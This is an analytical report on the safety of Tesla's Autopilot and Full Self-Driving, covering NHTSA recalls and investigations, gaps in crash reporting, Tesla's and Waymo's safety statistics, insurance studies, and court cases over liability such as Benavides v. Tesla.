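*NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, in Transport Topics, reports that Carnegie Mellon safety expert Philip Koopman took the letter as evidence that the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems and that Tesla had meant it to pacify the regulator. His suspicion was reasonable in May 2024, but NHTSA had asked for data that could settle the matter. It wanted weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separated into cars with and without the remedy, as well as the number of warnings and the number of cars with the single-pull setting switched on. With those figures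 and a reliable list of crashes, analysts could compare crash rates before and after the fix.

The public has not seen Tesla's answers because the company asked for confidential treatment of its entire first response (NHTSA, *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla*, 2024). In August 2024, NHTSA gave Tesla another week to send attachments about the updates Tesla had left out of the recall (NHTSA, 2024). The agency does not appear to have announced any outcome since, so the query seems to remain unresolved more than two and a half years after it began.

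NHTSA also excluded FSD from the questions in its letter. Tesla later relaxed the cabin-camera check for FSD, so even a favourable answer about Autopilot would not show how well Tesla now monitors many of its most frequent users.

### Investigations since the recall

The FSD investigation that is furthest along concerns poor visibility. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It also released software to detect when glare, dust or something similar had degraded the cameras' view, and to warn the driver.

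NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By March 2026, when it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and extended its review to 3,203,754 cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists six more incidents to examine.

In the crashes investigators had reviewed, the software failed to recognise ordinary conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more similar crashes, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A driver who can see glare still cannot tell how badly it has affected the software, and a warning just before impact comes too late to help.

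Tesla began work on an improved version of the detection software in June 2024. Tesla's own analysis was that the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. Without knowing which version a car was running, the agency would struggle to judge whether an update worked. The investigation was still active in August 2026, when NHTSA gave Tesla more time to answer some questions, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

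In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into whether FSD breaks traffic laws, after more than 50 reports of violations and a series of crashes. The investigation covers 2.9 million cars. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA said it would assess how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 9 March 2026 to hand over video and crash data, and it does not seem to have published a conclusion.

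The new investigation covers some of the same issues as Tesla's February 2023 recall of FSD Beta. Tesla has since replaced the code that drove its cars in cities, so the investigation doesn't show that the earlier fix failed. The overlap still shows a limit of recalling software that keeps changing, because a regulator may accept a fix for one version and then have to ask the same questions about the next.

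NHTSA has also closed cases without a recall. Tesla's Actually Smart Summon feature lets owners move a parked car short distances with a phone app. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency closed its investigation of the feature, which covered nearly 2.6 million cars, in April 2026. Some cars had hit parked vehicles, garage doors and gates, often early in a session when the user or the cameras had a limited view, but nobody was hurt. Tesla had released updates to improve detection of obstacles and blocked cameras.

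NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Smart Summon lasted from 6 January 2025 to 3 April 2026, according to the agency's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), so Tesla revised the feature several times while the agency was still examining it. Electrek counts six updates and reports that NHTSA found them adequate. It also counts 159 incidents (*NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents*), whereas Insurance Journal gives about 100 crashes. The low frequency and severity of the crashes probably mattered at least as much as the updates in the decision to close the case, since a car that hits a garage door at very low speed seldom injures anyone.

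In July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year-old investigation into unexpected braking that covered 695,000 Teslas. It said the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, is a useful comparison because its cars have no driver to misuse them. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that could pass a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. The cars sometimes slowed or stopped before driving on. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing the street. Waymo finished installing new software on 17 November, before it filed the recall.

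In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

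Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but the rate of violations could still have fallen. NHTSA had begun its earlier evaluation only in October 2025, so much of the period it examined came after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number is not public and that Waymo reports no citations since March. Even so, Waymo meant the update to keep its cars stationary behind school buses, and some of them still drove past. Waymo's recall seems to have been incomplete even though, unlike Tesla's, it did not depend on drivers responding to new warnings and settings.

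### What the crash reports leave out

Much of this evidence exists because of NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report certain crashes in which driver assistance or automated driving was on at the time or shortly before. Of the 467 crashes on which NHTSA based its Autopilot findings, the agency says 421 appeared in reports under the order or in the media, and only 12 in complaints from vehicle owners.

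A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Teslas send crash data over the mobile network, so the data may not get through if there is no signal or the crash damages the antenna. Even when the connection works, Tesla mostly receives data about crashes in which an airbag or another explosive-triggered safety device went off. NHTSA calculated that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. It also found Autopilot crashes, some of them severe, that Tesla's data link had not captured.

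Most of the other carmakers NHTSA questioned had less automatic reporting than Tesla and relied mainly on customers to report crashes. This makes it unfair to rank companies by the number of crashes they report, since the one with the best automatic reporting may look the most dangerous. NHTSA thought better reporting did not fully explain Tesla's numbers, but it avoided a simple comparison of rates and also examined how the crashes happened.

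Reports can also arrive very late. The fatal crash in the low-visibility investigation happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it under the order seven months later, on 27 June 2024. Tesla began developing the improved detection software the next day. It told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

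The public sees less of the crash records than the regulator does. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further deaths from NHTSA filings in November 2026 and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted records. Driver assistance now changes every few weeks, so the software version is one of the most important facts about a crash. If a company withholds it, nobody outside the company and the agency can tell whether the crash happened before or after a given fix.

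## Has gradual release made driving safer?

Crash reports show how driver assistance fails, but judging the overall risk also requires knowing how far the cars drove. Companies that release software in small steps argue that the practice saves lives over time, even if early versions make mistakes that later ones don't.

### The case for releasing early

*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), a report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND, quantifies this argument by modelling future US road deaths in 500 scenarios. In one, autonomous cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They become 90% safer by 2035 and eventually cover 80% of all miles. In another, regulators delay the cars until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. By 2070, early release saves 1.1 million lives and late release 580,000. Early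 release saves more lives over the long term in every scenario, and over the short term in most.

The model depends on the idea that cars improve by driving. In 2017 developers had only small fleets with trained safety drivers, so miles built up slowly. Tesla avoided this limit by having its customers supervise the system. By late April 2026 customers were driving about 29 million miles a day with FSD, twice as many as in January, according to Electrek. At that pace, a situation that arises once in ten million miles, which no test track could supply, comes up about three times a day.

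Tesla can also send a correction to every car over the air, and it argues that it learns from each crash (The Driven, 2023). But sending the update is only the quick part of fixing a problem. Almost two years after work began on Tesla's poor-visibility fix, NHTSA still did not know which cars had it. Former Tesla employees who labelled driving videos told Reuters (2026) that each FSD update improved some behaviours and worsened others. One said that the average distance between driver interventions, shown on screens in their office, went up and down "like the stock market".

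RAND's result also doesn't carry over directly to supervised systems. Kalra and Groves modelled cars that drive themselves and are already slightly safer than people. With a Level 2 system, the driver and the software together have to be safer than the driver alone, and the research on attention gives reasons to doubt that they always are. Kalra herself favoured something between early release and waiting for near-perfection, because a public backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry. She and Groves added that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had become safer than a person. (Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles. RAND says he had no influence on the work.)

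### Tesla's numbers

Tesla says it can already show that its cars are safer with FSD. Its US figures in July 2026 were one major collision per 5.5 million miles with FSD, and one per 2.2 million miles for Teslas that people drove themselves with emergency braking and similar features (IT之家, *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据*, 2026). In spring 2026, Electrek reported that Tesla estimated one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver.

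The comparison with the average driver is the weakest. Tesla relies on airbag deployments to count major collisions in its own cars. For the national figure, it divides all US vehicle miles by the number of vehicles in a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Many cars need a tow after crashes too mild to set off an airbag, so the national figure includes crashes that Tesla would not count for its own cars.

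Tesla defends the towing sample as the closest match in severity. But the same federal data also include airbag deployments, and Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, used them to redo the calculation for Reuters. Tesla executives had been saying that cars with its driver assistance went ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. When Benedetti counted only crashes with airbag deployments for both groups, the ratio fell to about three. Tesla has since removed Autopilot miles from the figures, which lowered its claim to seven times, but it kept the towing baseline. Benedetti's correction would reduce that seven to a little over two.

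Even the corrected ratio compares newer cars with older ones. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon safety expert, told Reuters that such a comparison was like boasting that a jet is faster than a World War II bomber. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average US vehicle is 12.8 years old, and many older vehicles lack automatic emergency braking.

Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the most valid, and it is much better than the others. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies prepared for European regulators, gives collision rates by type of road in North America. The table shows major collisions per million miles from January to October of each year. The manual column covers cars with active safety features, and the FSD columns cover only cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer computer and cameras.

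| Type of road | Share of manual miles, 2025 | Share of FSD miles, 2025 | Manual rate, 2025 | FSD rate, 2025 | FSD rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 46% | 63% | 0.213 | 0.118 | 0.101 |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 10% | 11% | 0.459 | 0.144 | 0.241 |
| Urban collector (busier town streets) | 33% | 22% | 0.760 | 0.383 | 0.672 |
| Local access (residential streets) | 11% | 4% | 0.999 | 0.597 | 1.039 |

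Across all roads, the 2025 crash rate with FSD was 61% lower than the manual rate. But owners used FSD disproportionately on highways, where everyone crashes less. If FSD had kept its crash rate on each type of road but covered the same mix of roads as manual drivers, its overall rate would have been about 48% lower than theirs, so road type explains part of Tesla's advantage but not most of it.

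Other differences between the groups could explain more of the gap. Tesla did not adjust for weather, time of day, traffic, the driver's age or how complicated the driving was, and it says its results are associations and "not causal estimates". Owners choose when to switch FSD on, and Reuters cites research that drivers often avoid assistance in complicated traffic. The manual group also seems to include older Teslas, while every car in the FSD group has recent hardware.

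Takeovers also make the comparison less reliable. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from FSD in a dangerous situation and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts a manual crash, which lowers the crash count for FSD and raises it for manual driving. The size of this effect is unknown, but about a fifth of the accidental-override crashes that NHTSA examined closely happened five seconds or more after the override, so the longer window can matter. When a driver takes over and avoids a crash, both the driver and the software contributed to the good result.

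US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised most of these objections in a letter to NHTSA, which the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published in June. They added that Tesla's automatic reports can miss crashes that destroy the car's data link, a gap NHTSA had already found. This gap matters less for comparisons within Tesla's fleet, because crashes under manual driving can go missing in the same way. More usefully, the senators pointed out that NHTSA does not require carmakers to report how many miles their systems drive, so it cannot calculate a crash rate from the reports it collects. They asked NHTSA to make carmakers report mileage, road type and the data behind any public safety claim.

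Tesla has less evidence from Europe. The company reports that its engineers drove 793,000 miles there without a collision caused by FSD. At the manual rate in North America, that distance would produce about 0.4 major collisions, so a clean record is likely even if FSD makes no difference to safety. Tesla said in July that customers' cars were 5.2 times as safe on FSD as when driven manually. By September the ratio was 4.1, with 12 collisions on FSD, according to a Reuters report carried by Webull. With so few collisions, a handful more or fewer could change the ratio substantially.

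### What insurers found

Insurers can compare cars that have a feature with otherwise similar cars that don't, regardless of whether drivers switch it on. This avoids much of the bias from drivers choosing when to use the feature, but it also makes any effect look smaller, since the feature may be off for most of the miles driven.

In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the insurance-data arm of IIHS, compared claims for Nissan and BMW cars with different driver-assistance features (summarised in IIHS, 2024). Among 2017–19 Nissan Rogues, those with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, brought no further reduction. Among BMW and Mini cars, those with warning and emergency braking had 13% fewer of these claims, and those that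 also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding partial automation brought no significant further reduction.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, found that better emergency braking, rather than adaptive cruise control, could explain the 25%. BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had an emergency braking system that used a camera as well as radar. On some models this system worked at any speed, while the basic version stopped working above 35 mph.

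Insurance claims don't record the type of road, so minor collisions in town could mask a benefit on highways. Jessica Cicchino, who leads research at IIHS, therefore examined police-reported crashes of the same cars in 17 states. She focused on the crashes that partial automation might prevent, in which a car hits the one ahead or drifts out of its lane.

| Equipment on the Nissan Rogue | Change in front-to-rear crash rate |
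|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | −49% |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | −54% |
| ProPILOT Assist | −62% |

Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had lower crash rates, but something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible. The difference was just as large on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use the system. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. Headlights are a good candidate for the cause, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better-rated lights and the differences in crash rates were largest in the dark. For the BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes.

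These cars are old, and neither study could establish whether the automation was on at the time of a crash, so the studies are weak evidence about current FSD. An earlier comparison of GM cars with and without Super Cruise, which Cicchino cites, also found no meaningful difference in crash risk on highways. Cicchino's conclusion that there is "no convincing evidence" of a safety benefit is fair, but it is not evidence of harm.

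Newer results strengthen the case for emergency features but do not settle whether partial automation makes driving safer. In December 2025, HLDI published a study of Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023 (HLDI, 2025). The simplest package, with front emergency braking and collision warning, reduced property-damage claims by 13%, and the fullest reduced them by 39%, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported. The fullest package added pedestrian detection, rear emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, but the packages HLDI listed did not include lane centring. Mazda improved safety in steps, mostly by adding features that act briefly in an emergency, so the driver still does the driving and has no long stretch of automation to monitor.

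### The route without a supervisor

Google tested supervised automated driving before Tesla sold it. Around 2013, it let employees use a highway driving system in ordinary traffic. They had agreed to watch the road, but some stopped paying attention. The trial did not measure crash risk, but Google considered the inattention reason enough to drop the product and develop cars that need no driver, in the business that became Waymo.

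Waymo now has the stronger crash record. Kusano and colleagues, a team that includes Waymo researchers, compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human driving. They found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Their larger study, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

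Insurance data support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, which addresses the objection about vehicle age that undermines Tesla's national comparison. Waymo's researchers also compare crashes of similar severity and adjust for where the cars drive, and passengers can't hand a difficult junction back to a human driver.

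The results have limits. Waymo employees helped write the main studies, and the human benchmarks depend on estimates of how many crashes go unreported. The findings cover only the cities and roads Waymo chose. Waymo has also driven too few miles to show much about deaths. The US rate in 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), so human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over the 56.7 million miles in the largest study. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, but human drivers would still be expected to cause only about two deaths over that distance.

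### Separating the updates from the automation

Comparing Waymo's safety record with Tesla's cannot isolate the effect of moving authority to software in small steps while a customer supervises. Waymo also expands gradually, one city at a time, and it differs from Tesla in its sensors, maps and roads as well as in having no supervisor.

To measure that effect, researchers would need crash rates for each release. The closest public evidence is the change in Tesla's own rates between 2024 and 2025. On urban collector streets, major collisions with FSD fell by 43% per mile, a drop too large to attribute to chance, while the rate for manual driving hardly changed. Tesla released version 13 at the end of 2024 and loosened the camera check on drivers during 2025. If the looser check made drivers less attentive, the effect was too small to cancel the improvement on these streets.

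On highways, the FSD rate rose by 17%. That would be expected if drivers relax most where the system already works well, but the numbers are so small that they are compatible with anything from a 21% fall to a 75% rise. FSD mileage also grew about 4.5-fold between the two years, so the later figures reflect many new users and trips as well as new software.

Later totals are even harder to interpret. The blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% off highways and 160% on them from a year earlier. FSD's daily mileage doubled in the first four months of 2026, so much of the increase may come from extra driving. Motorhead also reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in a year. That shift can worsen the overall crash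 rate even if the software improves on every type of road.

Some of the metrics used to judge safety are affected by changes to the product itself. Tesla told European regulators that only 2.5% of FSD lane changes in North America came within seven seconds after a driver-monitoring warning, and offered this as evidence that drivers were attentive. But a company that relaxes its rules for issuing warnings will record fewer of them even if drivers are no more attentive.

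Tesla could run a much better test because it already sends software updates to some cars before others. If it chose the early group at random, it could compare the two groups' collisions while they ran different versions. At 29 million miles a day and one minor collision per 1.6 million miles, the fleet would have about 540 minor collisions in a month. With the fleet split in half, that is enough to detect a difference of about 25% between the two versions' collision rates.

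## Who is held responsible when supervised automation fails?

When a car crashes under a supervised system, carmakers argue that the driver is responsible, because the driver switched the system on, saw a message about keeping their hands on the wheel, and agreed to watch the road. In a court filing, Tesla (2025) wrote that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers."

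Critics reply that the carmaker's design encouraged the driver's lapse in attention. If a system steers well for hours, works on roads it was not built for and lets drivers look away for long stretches, some will stop watching the road even though they agreed to watch it. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the underlying question, how far a company must go to make its products foolproof, as an old one in product liability.

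In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named what the critics fear. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system that person barely controlled, which protects the technology and its maker. Elish drew on accidents such as the 1979 reactor meltdown at Three Mile Island and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447, after which public attention focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the automation they were working with. The idea applies only if the person had limited control, and drivers' control varies a lot from case to case.

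### Key Largo, 2019

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the fullest test of the two positions so far. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot on after dark on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction, where the car ran the stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

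On that kind of road, Autopilot limited its speed to 45 mph. McGee was going faster because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrides cruise control until the driver releases the pedal, while the software continued to steer. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled automatic emergency braking, a separate system that could work at up to 90 mph but never activated. McGee had taken back the decision about speed and left the steering to the software, and nobody was ready to stop the car.

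The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact. McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which was about 11 seconds of driving at his speed.

In the three months McGee had owned his Tesla, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot back on. On the last trip, he had already been locked out once and was one chime away from a second lockout. Tesla recorded this misuse but did little more to restrict him. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, thought the longer suspensions in the 2023 recall would probably have kept him off Autopilot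 that day.

McGee testified that he knew it was his job, not the car's, to respond to stop signs. He also said he had believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. A driver can sincerely accept responsibility for the whole drive while counting on the software for part of it.

### A third of the blame

Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). At trial, the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective because Tesla let it run on roads it was not designed for, checked attention through the steering wheel instead of a camera, and did not design the car to brake for hazards outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate, while Tesla blamed McGee alone.

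In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, 67%. It put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million if the judgment stands.

Juries don't explain their percentages, but one sensible reading is that this jury held McGee responsible for what he did on the trip and Tesla for what it had decided beforehand, such as where Autopilot would switch on and how easily a driver could clear a lockout. McGee took only part of the blame, whereas in a complete moral crumple zone he would have taken all of it. He also had far more control than the human operator has in Elish's concept, since he only had to look up.

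Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Insurance Journal quotes her finding that the evidence "more than supports" it.

### The appeal

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. The fullest is the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined.

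Under Florida law, a design is judged by the state of the art when the product was made. The Chamber argues that none of the three missing features was customary in 2019, and Tesla says the plaintiffs' experts never identified a comparable car that had all three. But GM's Super Cruise had two of them from 2017: it worked only on mapped roads, and it used a camera to monitor the driver. The NTSB asked Tesla for both kinds of safeguard that same year. Tesla has a stronger argument on the third feature, braking for objects outside the lane. It says tests of the most advanced 2019 cars found none that could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed, and the Chamber adds that such braking would cause more false alarms and risk rear-end collisions.

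Causation is probably Tesla's best argument. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee's phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in cars that lacked it. Cummings believed McGee reached for the phone because he thought the car would compensate for his inattention. Her view fits the research on attention, but she admitted having no data showing that Autopilot's name or its on-screen message confused drivers. The plaintiffs respond that a jury may weigh such evidence, and Bloom agreed.

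The parties also describe the danger differently. The Chamber says a company need not warn people that speeding through a stop sign while hunting for a phone is dangerous, because everyone knows that. A less obvious danger is that the car keeps steering smoothly while a foot on the pedal stops the cruise control from braking. Tesla warned of this in a message on the instrument panel. Deciding whether a silent message is enough for a driver with 23 lockouts is harder than the Chamber's version suggests.

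The Chamber argues most broadly that the verdict is an "innovation tax", since Tesla could have reduced its liability by offering no driver assistance at all. The verdict does give companies a reason to withdraw driver-assistance features, but the harm would depend on which ones they withdrew. The insurance and crash studies found large benefits from emergency braking and no convincing further benefit from automated steering, and the plaintiffs' case was mostly about how Tesla supervised and limited the steering.

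Tesla's supporters have a stronger case on punitive damages, which Florida allows only with proof of wrongdoing comparable to manslaughter. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), which arose from the Delray Beach crash, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages because Autopilot met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, calls the facts of the two cases materially similar and stresses that the jury put most of the fault on McGee. McGee's recorded lockouts might give the court a reason to treat the cases differently.

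Even if the punitive damages are upheld, the amount may be reduced. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million, while Tesla would apply it only to its own share. The Chamber points out that under Bloom's method, a company found 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensatory damages and could owe $3 million in punitive damages.

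| If the appeals court decides that ... | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| The cap applies to Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| The US Constitution limits punishment to the amount of compensation | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| Punitive damages are not allowed | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m |
| Tesla is not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

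Tesla has also asked for lower compensation or a new trial, saying the plaintiffs' lawyers inflamed the jury with Elon Musk's predictions and a false story about hidden crash data. But in October 2025, Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Electrek also reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, and that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March 2026.

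The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in the summer, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

### Why earlier juries sided with Tesla

Tesla won its first two Autopilot trials, both in California state courts in 2023.

| Crash | Who sued | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2019 | The driver | Jury found for Tesla, April 2023 |
| Riverside County, 2019 | Two passengers and the dead driver's estate | Jury found for Tesla, October 2023 |
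| Mountain View, 2018 | The dead driver's family | Settlement, April 2024 |
| Key Largo, 2019 | An injured bystander and a dead bystander's estate | Jury found Tesla 33% responsible, August 2025 |
| Contra Costa County, 2023 | The dead driver's family, including an injured passenger | Settlement, September 2026 |

In Los Angeles, Justine Hsu said Autopilot had steered her car into a kerb on a city street. Jurors said afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car could not drive itself. In Riverside County, a Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree, killing its driver, Micah Lee. The jury found no manufacturing defect. Tesla pointed out that Lee had been drinking and disputed that Autopilot was on, so the verdict is weak evidence of how well Autopilot keeps people attentive.

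The lawsuit by the family of Walter Huang, who died at Mountain View, was much closer to the Key Largo case, because phones had distracted both drivers. Tesla settled just before the trial and kept the terms confidential.

The Key Largo plaintiffs had a clear advantage over the people in these cases because Tesla could not argue, as it can with a driver, that Benavides and Angulo had agreed to supervise. They were standing beside a parked car. Their case also went to trial after NHTSA had published its criticism of Autopilot and Tesla had recalled two million cars. Three verdicts are too few to show which difference mattered most.

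Tesla has kept settling lawsuits over Autopilot crashes. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) describes the Contra Costa case, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck parked across a highway at about 70 mph. By settling, Tesla avoided a trial where jurors could have heard years of Musk's promises about self-driving. Confidential settlements compensate families but produce no public finding about the system's design.

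### Drivers in criminal court

Prosecutors have charged drivers and a test operator, but I know of no American prosecution of a carmaker over a fatal failure of supervised automation.

The strongest example of a moral crumple zone is the death of Elaine Herzberg. An Uber test car hit her in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, had been looking at her phone. The NTSB found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing how it classified her. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one. The NTSB put Vasquez's inattention first among the causes and listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

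A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. There was some basis for blaming her, since she was paid to watch the road and had not done so. But Uber had made most of the decisions that left one bored person as the last safeguard.

In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph and killed two people in a Honda Civic. Tesla did not release traffic-light control until April 2020, so stopping at the light was entirely his job. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and received probation in 2023. The case was widely reported as the first US felony prosecution of a driver using a mass-market partial automation system.

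The driver in the 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, faces a manslaughter charge, and a judge set his bond at $150,000, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). If the evidence that he floored the accelerator holds up in court, the case is a poor example of a moral crumple zone.

Criminal law tends to hold the person in the driver's seat responsible because prosecutors must usually prove that a particular defendant was reckless or negligent. It's much easier to prove that someone looked at a phone than that one engineer or manager, among hundreds, made a criminally careless choice about an alert. Civil law lets juries spread the blame more widely, as the Key Largo jury did.

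### The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", without waiting for a particular crash. An administrative judge agreed and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The department adopted the finding in December 2025 but put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any sales suspension.

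In February 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state and would face no suspension. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving." The case changed Tesla's advertising but did not interrupt its sales, and Tesla then sued to overturn the department's finding.

A regulator can act on what a name suggests to people in general, but private plaintiffs often have the much harder task of connecting it to a particular person. In the Key Largo case, there was no evidence that McGee had seen Tesla's best-known promotional video or heard Musk's claims, although he had probably watched other videos about the car. Tesla is using a similar argument against buyers in a class action over its self-driving promises. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports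 Tesla's objection that nothing proves they all saw the statement in question.

### Moving liability with the driving

Some companies have offered to take responsibility when their software monitors the road as well as steering. Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever its cars were in autonomous mode, though it sold no cars with such a mode at the time. Mercedes-Benz made a narrower commitment for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for slow highway traffic that it began selling in Germany in 2022. It said it would take responsibility if the system caused a crash while driving, provided the user had met their duties, such as taking over when asked.

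Such promises help with compensation, but only legislation can protect a customer from prosecution, as the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does. To qualify under the Act, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must answer for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the car drives itself, such as speeding or running a red light.

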